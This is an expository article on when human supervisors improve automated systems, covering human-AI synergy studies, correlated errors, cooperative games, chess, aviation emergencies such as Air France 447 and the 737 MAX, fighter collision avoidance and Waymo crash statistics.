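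The most useful finding for control is about dividing the work between the person and the AI. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis gave them separate parts of the task in advance. These showed a small gain over the better partner alone (g = 0.22), which could easily have been chance. The update drew on more experiments and found that teams with some division of labour did better on both measures. However, the researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and tasks that are easy to divide may suit teams for other reasons.

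A fact-checking experiment supports the same conclusion. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) looked for the best way to divide cases between people and an AI. The best policy let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and sent the uncertain ones to people, along with its prediction. Nearly all of the benefit came from dividing the cases this way. Showing people the prediction added a negligible amount, mainly because they were too confident in their own judgement.

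### Choosing a side when the two disagree

In over 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. When the person and the AI agree on a yes-or-no question, the team's answer is the same as the AI's, so the team can improve on the AI only through the person's decisions when they disagree.

Suppose a machine is right 90 per cent of the time and a person 80 per cent, and their errors are independent. The machine is right and the person wrong in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18 per cent of cases. The reverse happens in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8 per cent. They therefore disagree in 26 per cent of cases and are both right in 72 per cent. If the team picks the right side in a share *q* of the disagreements, then

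team accuracy = 72% + 26% × *q*

This exceeds the machine's 90 per cent only if *q* is more than 18/26, or 69 per cent, which is what a person would score on the disagreements by always accepting the machine's answer. A person who always chose correctly would bring the team to 98 per cent.

A more accurate machine is harder for a person to improve on. If the machine is right 99 per cent of the time, the same person has to pick the right answer in more than 96 per cent of disagreements, and even choosing perfectly adds only 0.8 percentage points. The supervisor's break-even rule follows the same logic, weighing rescues against wrong overrides.

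The same arithmetic gives rough estimates for the reviews and birds experiment, if we assume that errors were independent and that the team was right whenever both partners were. When exactly one partner was right, the team sided with that partner about 60 per cent of the time on the hotel reviews, whereas always following the AI would have given 69 per cent. On the birds, the team sided with the correct partner in about 86 per cent of such cases. People who always trusted themselves would have been right in 61 per cent of them, so the bird-watchers were using the AI's advice selectively and well.

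Expertise seems to help people decide when to defer to an AI. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) reports research on diagnosing skin disease in which non-experts deferred to an AI even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its mistakes.

### Why shared mistakes leave less to gain

People and machines often find the same cases hard, which reduces the number of useful disagreements. In the table, the machine is still right 90 per cent of the time and the person 80 per cent, but their errors coincide more often.

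| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | They disagree | Right choices needed to beat the machine | Best possible team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 26% | More than 69% | 98% |
| 0.25 | 5% | 20% | More than 75% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 14% | More than 86% | 92% |
| 0.67 | 10% | 10% | Impossible | 90% |

In the last row, the person is wrong every time the machine is, so no way of choosing between their answers can help.

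In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers and colleagues asked 145 people to classify distorted pictures and used a statistical model to combine their answers with those of image-recognition programs. Combining a person with a program could give more accurate answers than combining two people or two programs, because people and programs tended to make different mistakes. A less accurate partner could therefore still be useful if its mistakes were different enough.

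In that study, a formula combined the judgements, so nobody had to decide whether to accept advice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reports that synergy is well documented when researchers combine independent human and AI judgements this way. The information needed for synergy is therefore often available, but teams lose it when a person has to weigh the machine's answer against their own.

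Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, derive a limit for rules that combine two partners' answers using each partner's confidence. If both partners are equally accurate and barely better than chance, such a rule can help only when the correlation of their errors is below about 0.5. The simple formula for this threshold does not extend to more accurate partners. For two partners who are each right 80 per cent of the time, it gives 3.2, but a correlation cannot exceed 1. The limit also does not cover partners who discuss a problem and reach an answer that neither had at the start.

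### Counting the same evidence twice

Errors often coincide because the person and the machine use the same evidence. Suppose an operator and a monitoring program both read one pressure gauge, and the reading makes a fault four times as likely as no fault. The program's alert that a fault is probable adds no information, so the odds are still 4 to 1. An operator who treats the alert as independent evidence multiplies the two odds and gets 16 to 1. If the operator then hears the pump running normally, which favours "no fault" by 8 to 1, there is probably no fault, but the operator still believes in one by 2 to 1.

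An experiment with radiologists found signs of correlation neglect, the error of treating related pieces of evidence as independent. One of the researchers told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and also treated its assessment as independent of their own, although both were based on the same chest X-ray. AI assistance made them more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. Overall, the highly capable tool produced no measurable improvement, according to Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*.

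Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, built a mathematical model in which a person and an AI each see some of the available clues. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person adds up the evidence from both sources, weighting the AI's evidence by how much they trust it, and may ignore the overlap.

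Their formulas can be illustrated with a person who is right 80 per cent of the time, trusts the AI fully and ignores the overlap between the AI's clues and their own. If half of the AI's clues are also the person's, the team does best until the AI alone reaches about 86 per cent accuracy, after which the AI should work alone. If nine-tenths of the clues overlap, the team does best only when the AI's accuracy is between about 77 and 81 per cent. Below that range the person does better alone, and above it the AI does.

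A person who allowed correctly for the overlap would never do worse with the AI than without it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), which uses an earlier version of the model, concludes that a steadily improving AI will eventually outperform the team if people do not get better at using it. The loss in these models comes from how people use information. It would shrink if they learned to allow for overlap, or if developers trained the AI to supply information its users lack.

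Kong and colleagues analyse data from ChatBench, an earlier experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with help from either GPT-4o or a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b. Among workers who first answered alone, accuracy rose from 61 per cent to 82 per cent with help. However, workers using GPT-4o scored 85.1 per cent, while GPT-4o alone scored 88.4 per cent on these questions. With Llama, the team and the AI scored about the same. In MIT's account of the research, *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, Zewe (2026) emphasizes the danger of an AI that tells people what they already know, but these data mostly show a different problem.

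Kong and colleagues estimate that the workers already had only 7 per cent of GPT-4o's clues and 13 per cent of Llama's, so double-counting cannot have done much harm. The workers' main mistake was giving the AI's evidence little more than a quarter of the weight it deserved. When they disagreed with GPT-4o, they accepted its answer 70 per cent of the time. A simulated worker who accepted it 92 per cent of the time reached 87.7 per cent accuracy, closer to the AI's own score but still below it. With Llama, workers simulated in the same way were slightly less accurate than the real ones, probably because real workers could read Llama's reasoning and notice when it was poor.

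### Conversation, feedback and practice

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed the same ChatBench experiment and reached a much more optimistic conclusion. In their analysis, people working alone answered 55.5 per cent of questions correctly, and their accuracy rose by 24 percentage points with help from GPT-4o and by 16 with help from Llama. They call this gain synergy, but by Vaccaro and colleagues' definitions it is human augmentation, because it is measured against the person alone.

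Riedl and Weidmann also report that people with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, which would be synergy by either definition. But they put GPT-4o's accuracy alone at 71 per cent, far below the 88.4 per cent that Kong and colleagues report. Kong and colleagues counted only cases in which the AI gave a definite answer, which probably explains part of the gap. The two analyses reach different conclusions about whether people improved on GPT-4o mainly because they use different figures for its accuracy alone. Anyone who compares an autopilot with and without a supervisor faces the same difficulty, because the result depends on whether a run that the autopilot hands back counts as a failure.

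Some of their evidence does suggest a real joint effect. People improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone. On questions that both partners would probably have got wrong, the pairs scored 4.6 percentage points higher (plausible range 0.9 to 8.1) than they would have by always adopting the answer of whichever partner was more likely to be right. Choosing well between two finished answers could explain that gain. But on the same questions, people who were especially good at working with the AI scored about 7 points higher (plausible range 0.2 to 13.5) than a hypothetical pair that gave the right answer whenever either partner had it. Choosing between two answers cannot achieve that, so part of their success probably came from asking follow-up questions, checking steps or combining partial answers.

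For comparison, Riedl and Weidmann examined an older experiment in which 1,621 people received fixed advice from an AI and could not discuss it. People with the AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. They achieved only 21 to 38 per cent of the gain they would have made by always choosing correctly between their own answer and the AI's. Most warnings in a cockpit or a car are closer to this fixed advice than to a conversation.

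Skill at working with the AI was only moderately correlated with skill at working alone (0.34). People whose messages took account of what information the AI had and needed also did better with it. The study cannot establish that this caused their success, but the results suggest that an organization could choose the wrong operators if it tested only their manual performance.

Another reason for the disappointing averages, according to Berger and colleagues, is that participants had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. They re-examined all 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that the typical experiment lasted one session, with 30 cases, no practice and no information about which answers were correct. Only ten of the papers included a condition with feedback on the outcome.

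| Condition | Number of comparisons | Team against the better partner |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 272 | g = −0.17 |
| With feedback | 98 | g = 0.12 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | g = −0.31 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | g = 0.30 |

Explanations may help only people who can find out whether the explained answer was right. The evidence is tentative, because both results with feedback are compatible with no synergy. No experiment compared the same task with and without feedback, so the tasks with feedback may have differed from the others in other ways. Still, people who get practice and see results have a better chance of telling whether they or the machine is right when the two disagree, which synergy requires.

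### Teamwork in games and simulated flights

In most of these experiments, a person received advice on one case after another. Cooperative video games are closer to control tasks because both partners act continuously and each has to respond to the other.

Many researchers use a simplified version of the game Overcooked, in which two cooks earn points for each onion soup they make and serve. The kitchens are cramped, so cooks who misjudge each other's movements block the way. Carroll, Shah and colleagues trained programs for this game in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Programs that learned by playing with copies of themselves scored very well with those copies but much worse with people.

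One reason is that each program had learned to rely on a partner that behaved exactly as it did. In a cooperative game, a partner who takes an unexpected route leaves such a program waiting in the wrong place. This is less of a problem in competitive games, where an opponent who departs from the best strategy is usually easier to beat. The researchers then built a rough imitation of human play from recorded games and trained a new program to play alongside it. The new program did better with real people than the programs trained with copies of themselves.

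In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse and colleagues trained a program to work with people without using human recordings. It practiced with many different partners, including half-trained ones that played badly. It worked better with people than earlier programs did, and people preferred it. In both studies, the score rose because the machine changed, while the people were no quicker or more skilled. Part of what looks like a human limit on a team's performance can therefore come from a machine that has never learned to work with people.

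Adding a machine can also disrupt a human team. In *Super Mario Meets AI*, Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2023) had pairs of people gather ingredients together in a Nintendo game. After several rounds, they replaced one member of some pairs with a computer player. The computer was the better individual player, but these pairs performed worse. Coordination failures became more common, and the remaining people put in less effort. Less skilled pairs suffered most. An organization that automates one job in a crew could see a similar loss even if the machine does that job better than the person it replaced.

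In *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (2018), McNeese, Demir and colleagues studied crews of three, a pilot, a navigator and a photographer, who flew a simulated drone to photograph targets. Each crew's pilot was either a computer program, an ordinary participant or a trained expert. Crews with the program did as well on the overall mission as crews with an ordinary participant, but dealt with each target less efficiently. Crews with the expert did best on most measures. Related work on these crews found that members of those with the program volunteered less information to one another, so they more often lacked information when they needed it.

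A review by O'Neill and colleagues, *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (2022), found that teams with an autonomous member generally did worse than all-human teams. This comparison shows the effect of replacing a person with a machine, but testing whether people cap a team's performance requires comparing mixed teams with all-machine teams. In the Overcooked experiments, which made that comparison, all-machine pairs beat mixed pairs by a wide margin when the machines had trained together.

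Teams of humans and AI sometimes outperform all-human teams. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, had 2,234 people make advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. The teams with an AI made 50 per cent more advertisements per worker and wrote better text. However, people making advertisements have time to draft and revise, and a delay does far less harm than it does in a kitchen when the soup is ready.

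### What happened to human-plus-engine chess

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines stronger than themselves. Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year in León, Spain, he played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov explains that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

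In 2005 the website Playchess held a tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Teams of people and computers beat even Hydra, a purpose-built chess computer that defeated the leading grandmaster Michael Adams by 5½ to ½ that same year. The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who used three ordinary computers and were skilled at directing the programs, for example by making them analyze particular positions more deeply. Garry Kasparov concluded that how well people worked with the machine could matter more than the strength of the player or the computer.

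This looks like synergy even though the machine was far stronger than the person, a condition in which the meta-analyses found losses on average. But the tournament was not a clean test, because the winners had several programs to compare, so part of their advantage may have come from combining machines, and because chance plays a large part in a few games between unequal teams.

*Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared ordinary, computer-assisted and computer-only chess tournaments. Skill at ordinary chess did not predict success at computer-assisted chess, and was sometimes negatively related to it. As in the ChatBench experiment, working well with the machine was a separate skill.

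The value of that skill fell as the programs improved. By the disagreement arithmetic, a player who overrules a nearly perfect program has to be right almost every time. The best remaining test is correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the international federation allows computers. The great majority of top-level games now end in draws. Jon Edwards won the world championship that finished in 2022, so careful human direction could still produce an occasional win, but only with far more time than a normal game allows. Chess is probably a draw with good play on both sides, so there may be little left for the player or the program to add.

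Chess suits machines unusually well because its rules never change, the program sees the whole board and it can practise against itself without limit. People still contributed to human-machine teams for some years after machines had overtaken them, but that contribution then shrank to almost nothing. A similar decline seems likely in control tasks with equally fixed conditions, but we can't estimate from chess how long it would take on public roads.

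### From judgements to control loops

The disagreement arithmetic applies directly to control decisions with two options, such as whether a robotaxi should cross a junction or wait. It does not apply to continuous steering, because averaging two commands can produce a third that is better or worse than both.

Judgement experiments usually score only whether the answer was right, and many set no time limit. In a control loop, a correct answer can arrive too late to be useful. A driver with two seconds to respond could not get the gains that Riedl and Weidmann attribute to conversation, although a dispatcher replanning a route might. Results from judgement tasks therefore probably overstate how well teams would perform in a fast inner loop, and are a better guide to slow outer loops.

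Mistakes in control tasks also affect what happens next, whereas a wrong answer about one hotel review does not affect the next review. A needless correction can push the plant into a state that the machine would never have reached and must then recover from. But the person can also see an error developing and correct it while it is small, which a single verdict does not allow. The judgement experiments cannot show which effect is larger.

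Control should suit people better than the typical experiment did in one respect, because operators get the immediate feedback that most of the judgement experiments withheld. A driver who overrules the steering, for example, sees within a second whether the car moved closer to the middle of the lane. Operators also work with the same machine for months or years, while the typical participant saw 30 cases. Rieger and colleagues (2025) found that explaining an AI's weaknesses improved joint performance in a dynamic control task. However, operators' immediate feedback covers routine operation, and they learn almost nothing about when to distrust the machine from failures that occur once in several thousand hours.

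Of the judgement experiments, a study of intensive-care patients comes closest to monitoring a plant. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes how 450 nursing students and a dozen nurses each reviewed ten past cases. They worked either without help or with an early-warning program that predicted the chance of an emergency, marked important readings, or did both. The predictions strongly influenced the nurses' assessments, and the program's effect ranged from slightly improving performance to making it much worse. The cases were historical, so the study did not test whether anyone would have acted in time.

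The finding about the division of labour probably transfers best to control tasks, because control engineers reached a similar conclusion independently. The pilot of a fly-by-wire aircraft does not check each movement of the control surfaces, and a fact-checking system can decide its confident cases without a person checking each one. Both designs give the person a part of the job where human judgement has a reasonable chance of being better than the machine's. It is hard to know in advance which part that is, especially when the machine is confident and wrong.

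## What people add when the machine's model fails

Every automatic controller depends on a model of how the plant responds, what its sensors measure and what it should achieve, whether engineers wrote the model as equations or a network learned it from data. When a controller is confident but wrong, its model usually no longer fits the world. MonoRace's software, for example, could not handle an overloaded accelerometer until people diagnosed the problem and changed the software.

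The robustness argument for keeping people in control loops starts from the fact that designers can prepare a controller only for conditions they foresaw or their data covered. Outside those conditions, a person may recognize that the situation is new, give up the original goal for a better one, or use the equipment in a way nobody programmed. The argument is compatible with the machine doing better on every ordinary day, because rare failures can outweigh those gains.

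A person who notices the failure and takes over in time adds something only if they do better than whatever the designers could have installed instead, such as a second sensor.

Mary Cummings concludes that whether to keep a person in the loop should depend on how uncertain the task is. The National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018) records a talk in which she arranged tasks on a scale from skills through rules and knowledge to expertise. Engineers can automate a skill fairly easily if they have good sensors, but tasks get harder to automate along the scale, and the hardest are those that need expertise under high uncertainty. In her view, a machine can do predictable work alone and alert a person when something breaks, but a person must be in the loop wherever uncertainty is likely.

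Cummings gave the example of a stop sign that a computer-vision system read as a speed-limit sign after someone stuck a few pieces of tape on it. Cummings also described a small experiment on flying an uncrewed aircraft, in which supervisory control helped in normal conditions. In a simulated accident, supervisory control slowed things down but did no worse than manual control.

The rule of calling for a person when uncertainty is greatest is hard to apply, because a task's uncertainty depends on the machine as well as the surroundings. City driving looked far too uncertain for a driverless car in 2018, but several American cities now have thousands of them. The rule also requires a person to take over at the most difficult moment. Human judgement would be most valuable then, but the person's skill and attention may have faded too much for them to use it.

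### How often airline crews deal with faults

Airliners provide the largest body of evidence, because their crews have supervised automation for decades. The FAA's *OUFPMS Report*, which a working group completed for the American aviation regulator in 2013, combined accident and incident reports with data from trained observers who had watched crews on ordinary flights. It gives the share of cases in which an aircraft malfunction was a threat or a factor:

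| Type of case | Number of cases | Share with a malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flights | 9,155 | 20% |
| Major incidents | 20 | Over 50% |
| Accidents | 26 | 15% |

The working group concluded that pilots usually manage malfunctions successfully. Malfunctions are common on ordinary flights and in serious incidents short of an accident, but they contributed to only about four of the 26 accidents. Crews also adapt to bad weather, which was a threat on almost 60 per cent of ordinary flights, and to changes of plan. Only one flight in ten followed the plan the crew first entered in the flight computer.

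In over 60 per cent of the same accidents, the crew made a manual handling error, and in more than half, the investigators found that the pilots were out of the control loop and unprepared to take over. The working group had selected accidents that involved managing the flight path, so these shares do not describe accidents in general.

Later sources have made stronger claims about the malfunctions behind the 20 per cent figure. The FAA's working group called them a threat, while *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA report by Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), describes them as "requiring flight crew intervention". The pilots' union ALPA then used the figure to compare pilots' interventions with human error. According to its *The Important Data You Dont See* (2024), there were about 629,000 successful jet flights for every accident between 2007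 and 2016, and pilots intervened more than 157,000 times for each accident to which human error contributed.

The arithmetic works if human error contributes to 80 per cent of accidents, the upper figure that Holbrook and colleagues mention. A fifth of 629,000 flights is about 126,000, and dividing by 0.8 gives 157,000. But the result counts every malfunction that a crew handled, however minor, and only those human errors that ended in an accident. A better comparison would count only the malfunctions that would have become accidents if the crew had done nothing. If that was one in 157,000, crews prevented as many accidents as they contributed to. At one in 1,000, they prevented about 157 for each one they contributed to, and at one in a million, they contributed to about six for each one they prevented.

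The true share is probably well above that for today's airliners, since manufacturers design them assuming a crew will deal with faults. This is good evidence against removing pilots from existing aircraft, but much weaker evidence about aircraft designed from the start to handle their own faults.

### Two emergencies that went beyond the checklists

The FAA's working group cites two flights as examples of what pilots can do when procedures don't cover the situation. On 4 November 2010, Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380 with 469 people aboard, left Singapore for Sydney. About four minutes after take-off, a turbine disc in one of its four engines burst. Fragments tore through the wing, cutting wiring and hydraulic lines and puncturing fuel tanks.

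The aircraft still responded to the controls, so the crew stayed near Singapore while they worked out what had failed. The monitoring system displayed dozens of fault messages, many with their own procedures, and the crew took about 50 minutes to go through them. Five pilots shared the work because two extra captains were aboard for a check flight.

The crew did not follow every procedure. When the system called for a fuel transfer to balance the tanks, they declined because they did not know whether the damaged fuel system could do it safely. The landing-distance software at first gave no result. The crew knew the runway was dry, so they removed the entries for a wet one and got a result that left about 100 metres to spare. They tested the aircraft's handling at low speed and then landed without injuries, less than two hours after take-off. The designers had written sensible instructions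 for individual faults, but the crew recognized that some of them did not suit an aircraft with so many faults at once.

The crew of US Airways flight 1549 had much less time. On 15 January 2009, their Airbus A320 took off from LaGuardia Airport in New York with 155 people aboard and hit a flock of geese at about 2,800 feet. Both engines lost almost all thrust. The captain took the controls from the first officer and started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator that kept the flight computers powered, long before the checklist for a double engine failure called for it. The first officer began that checklist, but it was designed for a failure at a much greater height, and the crew completed only about a third of it.

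An air traffic controller offered runways at LaGuardia and at Teterboro in New Jersey. The captain judged that the aircraft could not reach either. He landed it on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after it hit birds, and everyone survived.

Investigators later had pilots try the return to LaGuardia in a simulator. Seven of 13 attempts succeeded when the pilots turned back immediately. When the investigators added 35 seconds for recognizing the problem and choosing a response, the attempt ended in a crash. They concluded that the river had offered the best chance of survival.

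The simulations also support the case for automation. A computer could calculate within a second which runways were in gliding range, so it might have been able to choose a runway landing, which human delay ruled out for the crew. The river may still have been the better choice, since a runway landing had about a one in two chance of success and a city lay below, but the computer could have chosen the river only if its designer had considered landing on water. According to the FAA report, the aircraft's automatic protection against flying at too steep an angle to the airflow also helped the crew.

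Engineers can sometimes automate what a crew improvises. In 1989, United Airlines flight 232 lost all the hydraulic power that moved its control surfaces. The crew steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines and reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, where 184 of the 296 people aboard survived the crash landing. NASA engineers then wrote software to fly an airliner by engine thrust alone, and in 1995 it landed a similar aircraft safely. With such software, people no longer have an advantage in that emergency, though they may still have one in emergencies nobody has foreseen.

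### A crew that lost a flyable aircraft

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 with 228 people aboard, was crossing the Atlantic at night when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot could not work without consistent speed readings, so it disconnected, leaving the crew in control.

The two co-pilots could have kept the aircraft flying by holding its usual pitch and engine power until the readings returned, which took less than a minute. Instead, the one at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift to hold it up. To recover, the pilots had to lower the nose, but the one flying kept pulling back for most of the descent. The captain returned from a rest break about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and did not work out what was happening either.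 The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone aboard.

The automation made the situation harder to understand. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the software rejected it as invalid. When the pilot lowered the nose, the measured speed rose enough to set the warning off again, so the correct action seemed to make matters worse. The co-pilots also had no training in flying manually at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

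This is strong evidence that a person does not automatically make up for a failed model. The crew had working engines, working control surfaces and a simple solution, and still lost the aircraft. Some newer airliners estimate airspeed from other sensors when the tubes disagree, which handles the original fault without relying on the crew to take over suddenly.

### When the machine keeps acting on a false reading

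In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the automation acted on wrong sensor data instead of handing over control. Boeing had given the aircraft larger engines, which changed how it handled at steep angles, and added software called MCAS to compensate. If a sensor on the nose indicated that the aircraft was at too steep an angle to the airflow, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

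A false reading from one sensor could make MCAS push down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally. The pilots could raise the nose with a switch, but about five seconds after they released it, MCAS could push the nose down again. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading caused MCAS, an automated flight control system on the Boeing 737 MAX, to repeatedly push the nose down on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit suggested cutting power to the motor that MCAS used to adjust the tail, and the crew flew on to Jakarta by hand. The next morning, a different crew took off in the same aircraft with the same fault. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, who countered it less effectively. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

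The following March, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 knew about MCAS and did cut the power. But the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual wheel that moves the tail. They switched the power back on, MCAS activated again, and all 157 people aboard died.

The first Lion Air flight supports the robustness argument because a person found a remedy for a fault that the software could not recognize. But of the three crews that faced much the same failure, two crashed, and the third recovered only with help from someone outside the required crew. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond to such a fault within four seconds, but one Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten in a simulator. The safety case relied on a quick human rescue, so its estimate of *r*, the probability that the supervisor rescues a failure, was too high.

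Boeing's redesign improved MCAS and gave pilots more control. The system now compares readings from the two sensors and stays off if they disagree. It activates only once per event and never pushes harder than the pilots can counter with the control column.

### When machines rescue people

Software can also supervise a person. Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, fixated on a target or unconscious from the force of a turn. Such crashes account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of pilot deaths in the F-16, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024).

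The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map. If a crash is imminent, the system takes control, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. *Fruits of Labor*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes how it saved a pilot who had lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and estimates that it can prevent 98 per cent of deaths from ground collisions in the F-16. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both organizations helped develop the system, but these saves are easier to believe than most because an F-16 diving at the ground with an unconscious pilot would almost certainly have crashed, whereas nobody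 knows how most of the malfunctions that airline crews handle would have ended without the crew.

The break-even rule for supervisors helps to explain the design. A supervisor does harm by overriding correct actions, and a fighter pilot often has good reason to fly low and fast. The US Air Force's Air Combat Command therefore requires the system to act only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground. Because a computer reacts quickly, it can wait until almost the last moment, by which time an attentive pilot would already have pulled up. A human supervisor would have to intervene seconds earlier, when many of the dives that looked dangerous would still be intentional, and so would override more correct actions.

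Airliners carry a similar system for avoiding one another, but it only advises the pilots, who control the aircraft. On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was working alone at two stations while colleagues rested and technicians serviced the equipment. The controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the collision-avoidance systems on the two aircraft, which coordinate their advice by radio, advised the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend.

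The Boeing's crew followed the collision-avoidance system, while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction without knowing what the system had advised. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard. Either source of advice would have separated the aircraft if both crews had followed it. The rules at the time did not state clearly enough which one took priority, and aviation authorities later made explicit that pilots must follow the system. Engineers also improved the system's ability to reverse its advice when one aircraft does the opposite of what it recommended.

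Pilots had better reason to follow the collision-avoidance systems at Überlingen than MCAS on the 737 MAX, because the collision-avoidance systems had much better information. They measured the positions of both aircraft directly and more often than the controller's radar did. MCAS relied on a single sensor and did not use a second one that could have exposed the fault. A crew with seconds to act can't check the quality of a system's data, so designers and regulators have to do so beforehand and tell crews which systems to follow and how to shut off the others.

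### Driverless taxis and the average human driver

Robotaxis carry passengers with nobody at the controls, so they allow a comparison between machines and human operators that aviation does not. The newest peer-reviewed study of their crash rates, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, covers 56.7 million driverless miles. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from federally required reports and human drivers' crashes from police records. They matched the two by vehicle type, road type and location, leaving out freeways.

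Crashes are more common in dense districts, so comparing robotaxis with human drivers in the same city would not have been enough. Suppose people have 6 crashes per million miles in the city centre and 2 in the suburbs, and drive a quarter of their miles in the centre. Their average is 3. If a robotaxi drives three-quarters of its miles in the centre, the fair human benchmark is 5. Kusano and colleagues adjusted the human rates in this way for the areas where Waymo's cars drove. They also raised the human injury figures to allow for the roughly one-third of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police.

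*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes the results. The largest reduction was in crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and injury crashes involving a single vehicle also fell significantly. Waymo has since applied the same method to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026:

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
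| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Critics object that the company is assessing its own product. Zipper (2026) argues in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that the safety of robotaxis remains unproven and that cities have better ways to prevent deaths. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that the difference in serious injuries is about tenfold, but accepts that outside analyses would be more credible.

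*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a study of robotaxi crashes from 2021 to 2024 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body that insurers fund. The three researchers read the crash reports and counted each crash that at least two of them thought a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 60 to 75. The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but 35 per cent in San Francisco, and there was none in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles.

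This largely resolves the objection about independence, although Waymo still supplies the mileage figures. No other robotaxi company publishes enough mileage for such a comparison, so the result does not extend to driverless cars in general.

A more serious objection is that the human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues point out that it measures how people drive on average, not how well a person can drive. Waymo reports that its advantage in insurance claims remained large when researchers compared it only with newer cars, but this comparison does not isolate sober, attentive drivers. This matters for whether human involvement caps performance, because an operator whom a company selects, trains and monitors may be much better than the average motorist.

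Nearly half of the Waymos in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside, which reduces the number of people who can be hurt. Empty cars cannot explain the whole difference in injuries, because airbag deployments fell about as much and do not depend on whether the car is occupied. The matching also leaves out time of day, and none of the cities has much snow.

Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out some harm, because it covers only surface streets and counts only crashes in which something touches its car. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an SUV that tried to drive around a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Police records of human crashes also omit vehicles that nobody hits, so it is unclear whether the omission favours Waymo or human drivers.

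### How many miles a fatal crash rate needs

The evidence is strong for injuries and still thin for deaths. If fatal crashes occur at random at a rate of λ per mile, the probability of having none in R miles is e^(−λR). To show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below λ, this probability must be at most 5 per cent, which requires

R = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

*A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) uses a human rate of 1.42 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. A robotaxi fleet would need to drive about 211 million miles without a fatal crash to show a lower rate. It would need 422 million to show a rate less than half the human one, and the paper doubles this to 844 million as a safety margin. One fatal crash, whoever caused it, would raise the 211 million to 334 million.

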